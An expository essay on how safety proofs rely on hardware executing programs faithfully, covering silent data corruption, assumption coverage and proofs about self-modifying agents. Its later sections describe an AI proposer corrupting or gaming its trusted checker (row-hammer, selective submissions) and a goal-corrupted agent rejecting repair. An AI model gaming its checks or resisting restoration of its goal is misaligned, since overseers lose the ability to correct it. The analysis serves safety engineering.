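# Safety arguments that assume hardware faithfully executes the specified program

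## What it means for hardware to execute a program faithfully

Many arguments that an AI system is safe are arguments about a program. Someone might prove that the program never takes a certain kind of action, or examine a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs) and conclude that the model lacks some dangerous ability. Both conclusions are about a mathematical object, but any harm would come from a physical machine, so the argument has to assume that the machine runs the program correctly. This assumption is called faithful execution, and it means that the machine passes through the states that the mathematical model of the program predicts. Computers usually do this, which is probably why the assumption so often goes unstated.

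### Programs and devices

A program, in the mathematical sense, is a rule that determines the next state from the current state and an input. A state consists of the contents of every memory location and the position of the next instruction. The rule is abstract, so it cannot wear out or overheat. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle uses "program" for this mathematical object and "code" for the executable artefact that creates signals on a computing device. He argues that mixing up the two causes confusion about what it means for software to be correct.

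Voltages in a computer vary continuously, and engineers agree to read some as 1 and others as 0. Turing (1950) granted that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps from one definite state to another, but he thought it useful to pretend that some do. He wrote that in nature, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, but that small disturbances do not grow like this in a digital machine. They don't grow because each circuit restores a slightly weak signal to full strength before passing it on. However, a disturbance large enough to turn a 0 into a 1 leaves the machine in a state just as definite as the right one, and the circuits then preserve the wrong value just as they would have preserved the right one.

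The same paper distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. An error of conclusion happens when the machine's output has a meaning and that meaning is false. For example, a machine in perfect order might repeatedly type "0 = 1". Likewise, a language model that states a falsehood while its hardware works properly makes an error of conclusion. Turing observed that philosophers like to ignore errors of functioning and so end up discussing abstract machines, which are "mathematical fictions rather than physical objects" and by definition cannot have such errors.

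### The form of the argument

The safety arguments at issue all have the same form:

*If the device realises model M, and M has property P, then the device has P.*

"Realises" needs a definition. Let δ be the model's transition rule, xₜ the physical state of the device at step t, iₜ the input at that step, and f the encoding by which engineers read a model state off a physical one. The device realises M over some period if it starts in a state that M allows and if, at every step in the period,

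f(xₜ₊₁) = δ(f(xₜ), iₜ).

By induction, the states read off the device then form a run of M, so anything true of every run of M is true of this one.

The words "at every step" matter because a common way to prove a program safe is to show that it starts in a safe state and that each step from a safe state leads to another safe state. If one bit flips, the machine may land in a state that no run of M would reach. From there it can follow the program exactly, but the proof does not cover where it goes. P might still hold, by luck or because the flipped bit did not matter, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it. P must also concern something that M represents, so a model that leaves out temperature cannot support a conclusion about overheating.

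Researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed the Viper microprocessor in the 1980s for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control, and they wanted a formal proof of its correctness from the start. Avra Cohn, who worked on the proofs at Cambridge, pointed out in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip. She could prove only that one description of Viper agreed with a more abstract one. The most abstract description covered how each instruction changes the memory and the visible registers (small stores inside the processor). The most concrete one she analysed, the "block model", covered units such as the arithmetic circuitry but left out gate layout, transistors, electrical effects and timing.

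Even at that level, Cohn had to assume that nobody resets the machine halfway through an instruction and that its time-out mechanism never fires before she could work out what the block model does with each instruction. In a formal theorem, such assumptions are explicit, as the "if" half of an implication, but summaries tend to omit them. Promotional material for Viper offered customers a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it", though no such proof existed or could have existed.

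In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification is impossible in principle, because properties proved of an abstract program carry no guarantee for the physical program in a computer's memory. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that theoretical physics also consists of theorems about models, and that people have used those theorems to land on the moon. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that verification makes testing unnecessary. Paulson has the stronger argument. Fetzer was right that no proof about an abstract program M can establish that a device realises M, because that is an empirical claim. But it does not follow that the claim is false, or that nobody can collect good evidence for it.

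The conclusion can also fail for reasons unrelated to hardware. M may lack P despite the proof, because a step does not follow or the software that checked it had a bug. Or P may be the wrong property. Smith, writing about the limits of program correctness, recalls a system that encountered an unexpected reflection from the moon. Perfect hardware would not have helped, because the designers had not accounted for the moon. Both problems are serious and have large literatures. Hardware is responsible for the failure only when the device does not realise M.

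The claim "the device realises M" can also be false because the model M is inaccurate, even if the device has no defect. Cohn found minor errors in two of the formal descriptions of Viper, but the manufactured chips appeared to be free of them. *Modelling Hardware*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides, lists both inaccurate design models and fabrication defects among the reasons why formal proof cannot guarantee that actual chips will work.

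### Fault, error, failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) tried to define failure, error and fault in a way that specialists in several fields could accept. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and an error can disappear without causing a failure, for instance when the program overwrites a bad value before using it. Which term applies also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it.

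Their definition of "fault" includes programming mistakes. For questions about hardware, it is more useful to define a fault narrowly, as a physical event or defect that makes a component depart from its specified behaviour. Under this definition, a programming mistake is not a fault, because the hardware executes the mistaken program faithfully.

Some failures crash the machine or leave a message in a log. In silent data corruption, the machine delivers a wrong result without any error signal. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in language model training, the computation continues with the corrupted value as if it were valid. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which presents a tool for finding defective processors, rates such corruption as more dangerous than crashes in many production settings, because most server software can tolerate a crash but not wrong data that nobody notices.

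Safety arguments are also vulnerable to hardware that makes an error and keeps running. A machine that halts cannot take a forbidden action, though it can fail to take a required one, such as shutting down a reactor. If it instead continues with a wrong number, it can do anything that number leads to. Most system software assumes that processors are "fail-stop", meaning that they either work correctly or halt. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls this assumption a fiction, whose consequences were long kept from everyone by factory tests and operation within specifications.

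### How hardware goes wrong

A cosmic-ray particle passing through a chip can flip one bit without damaging the chip, which gets the right answer if it repeats the computation. How much the flip matters depends on the bit. Much AI training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and seven for the fraction. Xia and colleagues give the rule for the exponent: provided the result is still finite, flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number's size by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides by the same amount. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 changes it to 0.50390625, which hardly matters, but flipping the highest exponent bit (j = 7) changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Memory often has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the circuitry find and repair a flip, but these do not cover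 every part of a processor. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) adds that radiation may become a larger concern if companies go ahead with proposals to put data centres in space.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook engineers traced files missing from a database to a defective processor core. Before unpacking a compressed file, the software computed the file's size to check that it was above zero. On one machine, this computation sometimes returned zero for valid files, so the software never wrote them out. The machine's logs showed no errors. The engineers found that core 59 of its processor always returned 0 when it computed the integer part of 1.1<sup>53</sup>, which is 156. The same core correctly returned 142 for 1.1<sup>52</sup>. The fault was the defect in core 59, which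 was dormant for most inputs; the error was the zero in memory; and the failure that the database's users saw was the missing files.

Such defects can pass factory tests and show up later. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most of the corruption that operators see in large training runs to latent defects that act only under certain conditions or after enough stress over the hardware's life. Xia and colleagues protect part of the training computation by running it twice and comparing the results. This is sensible for the one-off faults they assume, but it misses defects that produce the same error each time. Core 59 would have returned zero in both runs, so the comparison would not have detected the error.

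Running the computation on a second chip of the same type would have exposed core 59, but it would not expose a design mistake, because every chip of that type shares it. *SiliFuzz* calls these mistakes logic bugs, as opposed to electrical defects, which affect one chip or a few. Dixit and colleagues give the example of a circuit that manages the cache (fast memory close to the processor core) and misbehaves in one particular power state. Manufacturers publish the design mistakes they know about as "errata", and according to Avižienis and colleagues they typically keep finding new ones for as long as the processor is in use. Catching such a mistake by comparison requires a second chip with a different design.

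A chip without defects can also compute incorrectly if it runs outside the voltage, temperature and clock speed ranges its manufacturer specifies. For example, if the clock runs too fast, an adding circuit may store its result before the carry has reached the last digit. It adds correctly again when the clock is slowed down. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists aggressive voltage and frequency scaling, ageing circuits and latent defects as common origins of faults that persist or recur.

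Finally, people can cause faults on purpose. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of someone who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer until it produces errors, then uses those errors to get past the software's security. Such an attack can work even if the program is flawless and the attacker doesn't change it. Because the attacker chooses the time and the target, the statistics of accidental faults are a poor guide to tampering.

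### Between the specification and the chip

Fault-free hardware is not enough to guarantee faithful execution, because the chip runs machine instructions that a compiler produced from source code, and it applies them to fixed-width numbers. "Faithful" therefore has to cover every step from the specification to the physical result.

The search for core 59 shows how long the path can be. The source code called a power function in Scala. One compiler turned it into Java byte code, an intermediate language, and a second compiler turned that into machine instructions while the program was running. The engineers' first listing of those instructions came to 430,000 lines. The fault turned out to be in the silicon, but the engineers had only a wrong answer to go on, and any of the layers above could have produced it. Even CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, had bugs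 in the parts that the proof does not cover, as Paulson notes.

People usually write the mathematics of a learning system in real numbers, but chips use finite-precision formats that round many results. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 gives 256, because the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it down. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258, so a compiler that regroups a sum can change the answer, although regrouping would be harmless for real numbers. Every component still meets its specification. But if M is a model in real numbers, the device does not realise M, and a proof about M needs a further argument that P still holds under rounding.

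*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* compares machines already flagged as unhealthy with healthy ones. To attribute differences in the results to the hardware, it uses a compiler that makes execution deterministic and gives both groups the same training setup. It treats what a healthy chip computes from the same instructions as correct. That is the right standard for finding bad chips, but it would not reveal a compiler bug, which would affect both groups alike.

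A proof's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the proof's conclusion to hold but that the proof itself does not cover. It nearly always includes the chip. It also includes any unproved claim about rounding, and it includes the compiler unless someone has verified the compiler or the machine instructions directly. Cohn adds the program that checked the proof, the operating system, and the computer that ran them both. Some projects, such as the verified operating-system kernel seL4, publish a list of what they trust, but many leave readers to work it out. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, where the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. They measure a system's trust in a component by the extent to which the system lacks means of tolerating that component's failures.

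## How to find the assumption in a safety argument and weigh it

In most safety arguments, the assumption of faithful execution is hidden in the definition of a symbol, or in the choice of a model whose memory never changes by itself. A reader can find it, and judge how much depends on it, in five steps:

1. List every statement that links a symbol in the argument to a physical thing.
2. Suppose that one bit or one instruction goes wrong, and ask whether the conclusion still follows.
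3. If it does not, work out whether the system then does nothing, acts wrongly once, or carries the error into later states.
4. Ask whether the fault could depend on what the system does.
5. Put numbers in.

To illustrate the steps, suppose an AI agent in a warehouse proposes commands for a robot arm. A small guard program checks each command against a stored list of permitted commands and forwards only those on the list. Someone has proved that the guard never forwards a command that is not on the list, and the safety argument concludes that the arm will never carry out a forbidden command.

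### Listing the links

In the proof, the list is a set L, a proposal is a value c, and forwarding is an event send(c). The conclusion about the arm depends on at least four assumptions about the physical system. The memory chip must store L and keep it unchanged. The processor must compare values as its manual describes. The value that leaves the guard must be the one it checked. Finally, the arm must move only in response to send(c), an assumption that would be false if a technician could also drive the arm from a handset.

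*Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) distinguishes assumptions that an operator can enforce through configuration, expectations about what an attacker can do, and "domain hypotheses", which are claims about the world that operators cannot control. Its example of a domain hypothesis is that hardware performs to its specification. Row-hammer attacks, in which a program repeatedly reads some rows of memory until bits flip in neighbouring rows, show that this is often false. A typical formal model implicitly rules out such attacks, because in the model only a write to a memory cell can change that cell.

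Such links are hard to find even for specialists. Murray and van Oorschot examined a formal model of an ARM processor with about 7,000 lines of definitions. The processor's manual labels certain results "UNKNOWN", meaning they may vary from moment to moment, but the model represents all of them by one fixed constant. This probably doesn't undermine the theorems the model was built for, which are about isolating one process from another. But the same model would almost certainly let someone prove that an instruction returns the same unknown value every time, which nobody should believe of a real chip. Whether a link is good enough therefore depends on the property being proved.

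### Breaking one thing at a time

A bit flip in L could turn the entry for a permitted command into the code for a forbidden one. A flip in c just after the comparison would make the guard send a command it never checked. If there were no match and the processor failed to jump past the sending routine, the guard would forward a command it should have blocked. In each case the proof is still valid, but the conclusion about the arm no longer follows from it. A flip in the guard's log file would not affect the conclusion.

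Murray and van Oorschot call yes-or-no proofs an especially brittle form of assurance. If one of a theorem's ten assumptions fails, the theorem no longer guarantees anything, even when the system is still nearly as safe as before. They doubt that a large proof loses all its value when one assumption fails, but they know of no way to measure what remains. Breaking the links one by one recovers some of this information by separating the faults that affect the conclusion from those that don't.

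Engineers can also deliberately inject faults into the physical machine. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that uses the results to estimate how well the system's protections cope. The method then combines those results with a model of how often faults occur, since injecting faults doesn't reveal their natural frequency.

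Few people who rely on a proof examine its assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot compare these assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which the customer discovers after the disaster. In February 2018 they found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explains why the proofs don't guarantee this.

### What the system does next

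If the fault makes the guard halt, the arm receives no more commands. That is safe in a warehouse unless the arm is holding something over a person. If the fault changes c after the comparison, the arm may carry out one forbidden command, but the guard checks the next proposal properly.

A flip in L is worse, because the guard will approve the same forbidden command every time the agent proposes it. If the agent proposes the command 20 times a day and an operator reloads the list once a week, a single flip can let through 140 forbidden commands. Reloading the list from a protected copy every hour would reduce this to about one, although the chance of a flip would stay the same.

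Classifying the outcome often introduces another assumption. For example, "If anything goes wrong, the guard halts" repeats the fail-stop assumption, which core 59 violated.

### Faults that depend on behaviour

Engineers usually express fault rates per hour or per machine, which treats faults as independent of what the program does. This works for faults caused by cosmic rays, but not for row-hammer, where the program's own pattern of memory access flips the bits, or for a defect like the one in core 59, which caused errors only on certain inputs.

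If a defective circuit gives a wrong answer for one input in a trillion, a program that sends it a million random inputs a day will hit the bad input about once in 2,700 years, but a program that chooses its inputs could hit it on the first day. Even without malice, a system that searches for high-scoring inputs will tend to find the bad one if the wrong answer happens to be a high score. In such cases the background fault rate is the wrong number to use in the safety argument, and it may be too low by many orders of magnitude.

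### Putting numbers in

Fix a period, say one year. During that year the machine either executes the program faithfully throughout or it does not, and harm can occur in both cases. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

P(harm) = P(harm and faithful) + P(harm and unfaithful).

By the definition of conditional probability, each joint probability is a product, which gives

P(harm) = P(harm | faithful) P(faithful) + P(harm | unfaithful) P(unfaithful).

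A proof about the program applies only to P(harm | faithful), where the bar means "given that". We can call the product P(harm | unfaithful) P(unfaithful) the hardware term.

To use invented figures for the guard, suppose that P(harm | faithful) is 10⁻⁹, the yearly chance of unfaithful execution is 10⁻⁴, and harm follows in 1% of those cases. The hardware term is then 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. The total is about 1.001 × 10⁻⁶, of which hardware contributes 99.9%.

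| Change to the example | Yearly probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A perfect proof, with no chance of harm under faithful execution | 1.000 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unfaithful execution ten times rarer | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Harm in 0.1% of unfaithful cases instead of 1% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |

Even a perfect proof would remove only a thousandth of the risk. Better memory, or reloading the list more often, could remove most of it. If P(harm | faithful) were instead one in a thousand, the hardware term would add only about 0.1% to the total, and strengthening the proof would be more useful than preventing bit flips.

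P(harm | unfaithful) is usually the hardest number to find. Someone with no good estimate can set it to 1, so that the probability of harm is at most P(harm | faithful) + P(unfaithful), or about 10⁻⁴ for the guard. Murray and van Oorschot are wary of attaching probabilities to a proof's assumptions without large amounts of data. Their caution is well justified for attackers, whose behaviour may change from year to year, but less so for accidental faults, which operators of large fleets can count.

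### Assumption coverage

Designers of fault-tolerant systems met the same problem decades ago. Their proofs typically assume that components fail only in certain ways, and that at most a certain number fail. In 1992 David Powell gave the name "assumption coverage" to the probability that such an assumption holds in the real system. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restates the idea as a formula. If X is the assumption, the probability that the real system has the desired property is

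P(property | X) × P(X) + ε,

where ε covers the cases in which the property holds even though X fails. Nobody can usually justify a value for ε, so a careful engineer claims no credit for it. The coverage P(X) is then an upper limit on the dependability that the engineer can claim, however good the proof.

In Powell's worked example, each unit fails on average once in five years and the mission lasts ten hours, so a single unit has a probability of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ of failing during the mission. A pair of units can tolerate one failure if the failed unit crashes, meaning it stops. If every failure is a crash, the pair fails with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ in his model. If 1% of failures are not crashes, and any one of these defeats the pair, the probability rises to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, nearly ninety times as high.

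Four units can tolerate one failure of any kind, and their probability of system failure is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The weaker assumption has higher coverage but requires more units, which makes it more likely that two will fail. In this example, the pair is better only if more than about 99.94% of failures are crashes. An engineer therefore has to know the coverage before choosing between the designs, and can't get it from a proof about either one.

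*Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees* (Latronico, Miner and Koopman, 2004) estimates coverage for a service with formally proven guarantees. The proofs assume limits on the number and kind of faults. Across 12,600 possible configurations, the probability that this assumption fails during a one-hour mission ranged from below 10⁻¹¹ to above 10⁻³, so a formal proof does not show how likely its assumption is to hold.

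These estimates also depend on whether someone thought of the right faults. Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, warns in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that designers call a failure mode "not credible" when its real probability is far greater than the requirements allow. This is a reason to ask how a coverage figure with many nines was derived.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The same question applies to the figure of 10⁻⁹ for the guard. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that if a report gives a one in a billion probability of catastrophe, that probability is conditional on the report's argument being sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million. This is the formula above, with "the argument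 is sound" in place of "faithful".

They apply this to the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven. One analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, which is more than a million times the estimate. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was below 10⁻¹² per year, so the gap had apparently not concealed any danger, but nobody knew that during those five years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme figure, from a physicist who spoke of a probability below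 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a later collider. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is vastly larger than the estimate.

Doubt about an argument can, in general, lower the probability of disaster as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this, but answer that a probability as small as 10⁻⁹ could rise much further than it could fall.

For the guard, doubts about the proof and about whether it covers the right property belong in P(harm | faithful), since perfect hardware would not remove them. If these doubts are as large as in the one-in-a-billion report, P(harm | faithful) is about 10⁻⁶ rather than 10⁻⁹. The total doubles to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and hardware accounts for half of it. Proving a stronger theorem would still achieve little, but having someone else check the existing proof, or produce an independent argument for the same conclusion, could help as much as better hardware.

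### Whether the list ever ends

A sceptic may say that step 1 never finishes. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of Spectre, an attack that became public in January 2018. Processors run some instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them, and these leave traces in the cache even if the processor then discards the results. Before Spectre was known, a careful author could have proved which parts of the cache a piece of code can change, listed every assumption that came to mind, and still been wrong. Future processors may also behave in ways that nobody thought to list.

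The usual reply is that a short explicit list is easier to check than a whole system. Klein, explaining the seL4 proof in 2009, wrote that it took 7,500 lines of code "out of the equation" and left people free to examine the rest. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence for this. It reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, all caused by false assumptions, mostly in the few hundred lines where verified code meets everything else. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. They then built a testing tool aimed at the assumptions, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They excluded hardware, however, so the study shows that examining assumptions is an efficient way to find software bugs, but not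 that any list of hardware assumptions is adequate.

The argument requires only one line, "the device realises M for the whole period", and a probability that this line is false. It does not require a list of every way in which a chip might go wrong, which the sceptic is right to say nobody can write. Operators can estimate the probability for accidental faults by counting wrong results across many machines, including results whose cause they never discover. The count will not cover faults that an attacker, or the system itself, learns to cause.

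## Checking proofs about self-modifying agents

Unlike the warehouse guard, whose program never changed, a self-modifying agent can rewrite its own program, including the part that decides which rewrites to accept. A proof about today's version is therefore of little use unless it also covers later versions. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for a rule that would let an agent approve its own successors by proof. They treat a rewrite as building a new agent that replaces the old one. A tiling agent is one whose rule for acting lets it approve successors with the same goal and a similar design, so that the design repeats like the pattern on a tiled floor.

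### The tiling argument

Suppose an agent, the parent, is deciding whether to build a successor. Let G be the statement that the goal is achieved. Both agents take an action only after finding a proof that the action leads to G. Building the successor is an action, so the parent first needs a proof that building it leads to G.

The parent could get one by working out in advance everything the successor will do. But then the successor could never do anything the parent had not already thought of, and there would be little point in building it. The parent therefore has to reason about all of the successor's possible actions at once, without knowing which ones it will choose. Write do(b) for "the successor takes action b", and Prov(X) for "a proof of X exists in the successor's formal system". By inspecting the successor's design, the parent establishes that for every action b,

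do(b) → Prov(do(b) → G).

This means that the successor acts only on a proof that the goal follows. The parent also needs to know that what the successor proves is true:

Prov(do(b) → G) → (do(b) → G).

Together these give do(b) → (do(b) → G), which is equivalent to do(b) → G, so the goal follows from any action the successor takes. The successor may also find no proof and do nothing, so the parent has to show separately that an inactive successor changes nothing important, and the rule has to count inaction as an acceptable outcome. A successor that follows the same rule can use the same argument to approve its own successor, and so on.

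The formula about the truth of the successor's proofs conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves "if X is provable in this system, then X", it also proves X. A system that proved the formula for every X would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. So a parent cannot in general trust the proofs of a successor that uses the parent's own system, and if each successor uses a weaker system, the systems eventually become too weak to continue the chain. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle and found technical ways around it, which they regard as only a partial answer. The obstacle would arise even on a computer that executed every program faithfully, and removing it would not make any computer more reliable.

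### Where the hardware comes in

LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* describes this kind of trust as possible in a "deterministic logical system" whose agents share axioms. The formulas apply to a physical agent only if the machine behaves like such a system.

The parent relies on inspecting a physical device, not on logic alone, to establish that the successor acts only on a proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff assume that transistors behave crisply and that motor circuits stay inactive unless the successor has a proof. Prov(X) means that a certain string of symbols exists, but the machine contains only a flag in memory, which its proof checker sets after reading such a string. If a bit flip sets the flag when the checker has read no proof, the successor acts, so do(b) is true even though Prov(do(b) → G) may be false.

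A motor can also move without any decision by the software, for instance when a failed transistor in its power circuit conducts all the time. The formula for an inactive successor has the same weakness because it relies on "takes no action" meaning that nothing moves, which depends on wiring and power supplies.

In a later version of the argument, the successor has sensors and can learn facts that the parent did not know. It uses those facts as premises in its proofs, so the parent has to assume that the sensors deliver only true statements. If a stuck bit makes a camera report a clear path when someone is standing there, the successor can give a valid proof that driving forward is safe, and its checker will accept the proof because the reasoning is correct. The trusted base therefore includes every sensor whose reports the successor may use, and the wires between those sensors and the processor.

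The parent's check also runs on hardware that can fail. If a fault makes the parent accept an invalid proof about its successor, the successor may lack the property the proof was supposed to establish, even if its own hardware works well. If the parent checks a design and then builds from a copy of it, a flipped bit in the copy can produce a successor whose design the parent never checked.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff knew that the world is not deterministic. Towards the end of the paper, they divide it into a nearly deterministic computer, which the agent reasons about by proof, and a probabilistic remainder, which it reasons about by expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). This is a sensible approximation for a single decision if hardware errors are much less likely than the agent's other mistakes. But a nearly deterministic computer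 still has some chance of error each time the agent modifies itself, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of modifications.

### Dividing the agent into a proposer and a checker

An agent that finds proofs about the real world would presumably be too large for anyone to show that all of it runs correctly. The 2013 paper reduces the problem by separating an untrusted proposer from a trusted proof checker. The proposer can use any method to find actions and supporting proofs. The checker allows an action only if every line of its proof follows from the axioms or from earlier lines.

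As an example with invented figures, suppose the proposer uses 10¹⁸ operations to find a proof, the checker uses 10⁹ to read it, and each operation has an independent 10⁻²⁰ chance of going wrong. The chance of an error is then about 1% in the search but only 10⁻¹¹ in the check. An error in the search usually just wastes time, because the checker rejects the bad proof, whereas an error in the check can let a bad action through. Checking also takes little enough computation to repeat, and because a proof is text, several processors of different designs can each read the same one. A defect like the one in core 59 would then let a bad proof through only if a different kind of chip had a matching defect.

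The division between proposer and checker works only if the proposer can influence the checker solely through the proofs it submits. On an ordinary computer, memory-protection circuits are supposed to ensure this, but a proposer that shares a memory chip with its checker could get around them by row-hammer, even without intending to. If a learning process reinforces whatever leads to accepted actions, and some pattern of memory access happens to corrupt the checker so that it accepts more of them, the process will reinforce that pattern too.

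Engineers could put the checker on a separate board and connect it to the proposer by one cable that carries only proofs. This would stop row-hammer, but the two boards might still share a power supply, and a sudden heavy load from the proposer could then lower the checker's voltage enough to cause errors. The list of hardware claims should therefore include that the proposer is isolated, as well as that the checker works. The isolation claim is arguably harder to support, because testing the checker alone provides no evidence for it.

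### A billion modifications

Yudkowsky's case for using proofs at all rests on what happens over many modifications. If each one has an independent chance p of corrupting the agent's goal, the chance of at least one corruption in n modifications is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a billion modifications, this gives:

| Chance of corruption per modification | Chance of at least one in a billion |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Practically 100% |
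| 10⁻⁹ | 63% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.5% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.1% |

If a method is right 999,999 times out of a million, an agent that relies on it a billion times will almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky concludes that the agent must not add a new, independent chance of failure with each modification. Proofs help because they all depend on the same axioms. If the axioms are true and the checker works, every theorem the agent proves is true. If there is a one in a thousand chance that some axiom is false, that chance is still one in a thousand after a billion proofs. Yudkowsky claims that failure is practically certain without something like this, but not that it makes an agent perfectly safe. He thinks it may be feasible because a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment.

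The argument is sound given its axioms, but transient hardware errors still cause the accumulation of risk it is meant to rule out. A cosmic ray may hit the checker during any check, whatever happened during the earlier ones. Suppose a checker silently gives a wrong verdict about once in a thousand years of running. A billion one-second checks take about 32 years, so there is roughly a 3% chance of at least one wrong verdict. If each check takes an hour, the expected number of wrong verdicts is 114. The total time spent checking therefore matters more than the number of modifications, and an agent whose proofs get longer as its design gets more complicated will face more risk with each modification. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since wrongly rejecting a good proof only delays the agent, and the checker can wrongly accept a bad proof only if it is given one.

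A permanent defect, such as a design mistake in the checker's processor, is present from the first check, so as with a false axiom, the chance that it exists does not grow with the number of modifications. But the longer the agent runs, the more likely it is to submit a proof that triggers the defect.

Suppose a bit flip changes the agent's stored goal from G to some other goal G′. The agent will now look for proofs that its actions lead to G′, and it will approve successors only if they act on proofs of G′. Executing the program faithfully from then on preserves G′.

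*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates the future by its current utility function. Such an agent has no reason to switch to a goal that is easier to satisfy, because the switch would be a loss by its current goal. But if a bit flip changes that goal from G to G′, the agent would reject a modification that restored G for the same reason. The repair has to come from outside the agent's approval process, for example from a circuit that reloads the goal from protected copies before every check. That circuit then becomes part of the trusted base. Many flips would probably turn the goal into nonsense, so that the agent found no proofs and stopped, but flipping the sign of a number can leave a well-formed goal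 that means the opposite.

Besides relying on proof, an agent can stop failures from accumulating by limiting its total chance of error. If it allows a 0.05% chance of error on its first modification and halves the allowance each time, the total never exceeds 0.1%, however many modifications it makes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents a system that also works with a fixed error budget. It admits a modification only if it passes a gate with an "anytime-valid" guarantee, which holds even if people check the results repeatedly and stop whenever they like. The system also keeps its base model frozen and limits changes to a small adapter and the software around the model. These precautions are needed partly because a self-modifying agent produces its own data and even its own evaluator, which violates the assumptions behind most statistical guarantees about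 learning.

Shrinking the error allowance does not make the hardware more reliable. A chip is as likely to err on the thousandth test as on the first, however strict the test has become. To keep hardware errors within the allowance, the operator would have to repeat later tests more times. The number of repetitions could grow slowly, because each independent repetition multiplies the chance of an undetected error by another small number. This again works only if the faults are independent.

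### Why "with probability 1 − ε" is not enough

The earlier argument becomes invalid if the rule is weakened to allow for the imperfections of all real hardware. Under the weaker rule, the agent acts on a proof that G follows with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is some tiny number. The parent cannot then validly conclude that G follows with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the successor does.

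Deductive reasoning is monotonic, which means that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. Probabilistic reasoning is non-monotonic. For example, the top card of a shuffled pack is red with probability one half, but the probability drops to zero if we learn that the card is a spade. The successor will usually know things that the parent doesn't, and its choice of action depends on them, so a probability that was correct before the choice can be badly wrong given the choice.

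In one version of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's illustration, an action pays $40 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if tails. The checker cannot observe the coin, so it calculates an expected payment of $25, and it approves any action worth at least $20. The proposer has observed the coin and proposes the action only when it shows tails. The checker's arithmetic is correct, but every action it approves pays $10 because it doesn't account for the proposer's choice to propose the action. The proposer doesn't have to be hostile, as any objective that happens to favour tails would have the same effect.

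The same thing can happen with hardware. Suppose a defect makes the checker accept one in 10⁹ invalid proofs, and the proposer, searching for something the checker will accept, submits 10¹² invalid proofs and one valid one. The checker accepts the valid proof and about 1,000 invalid ones, so an accepted proof has a 99.9% chance of being invalid, even though the error rate is still one in 10⁹. That rate is an average over proofs submitted at random, but the agent acts only on proofs the checker accepts.

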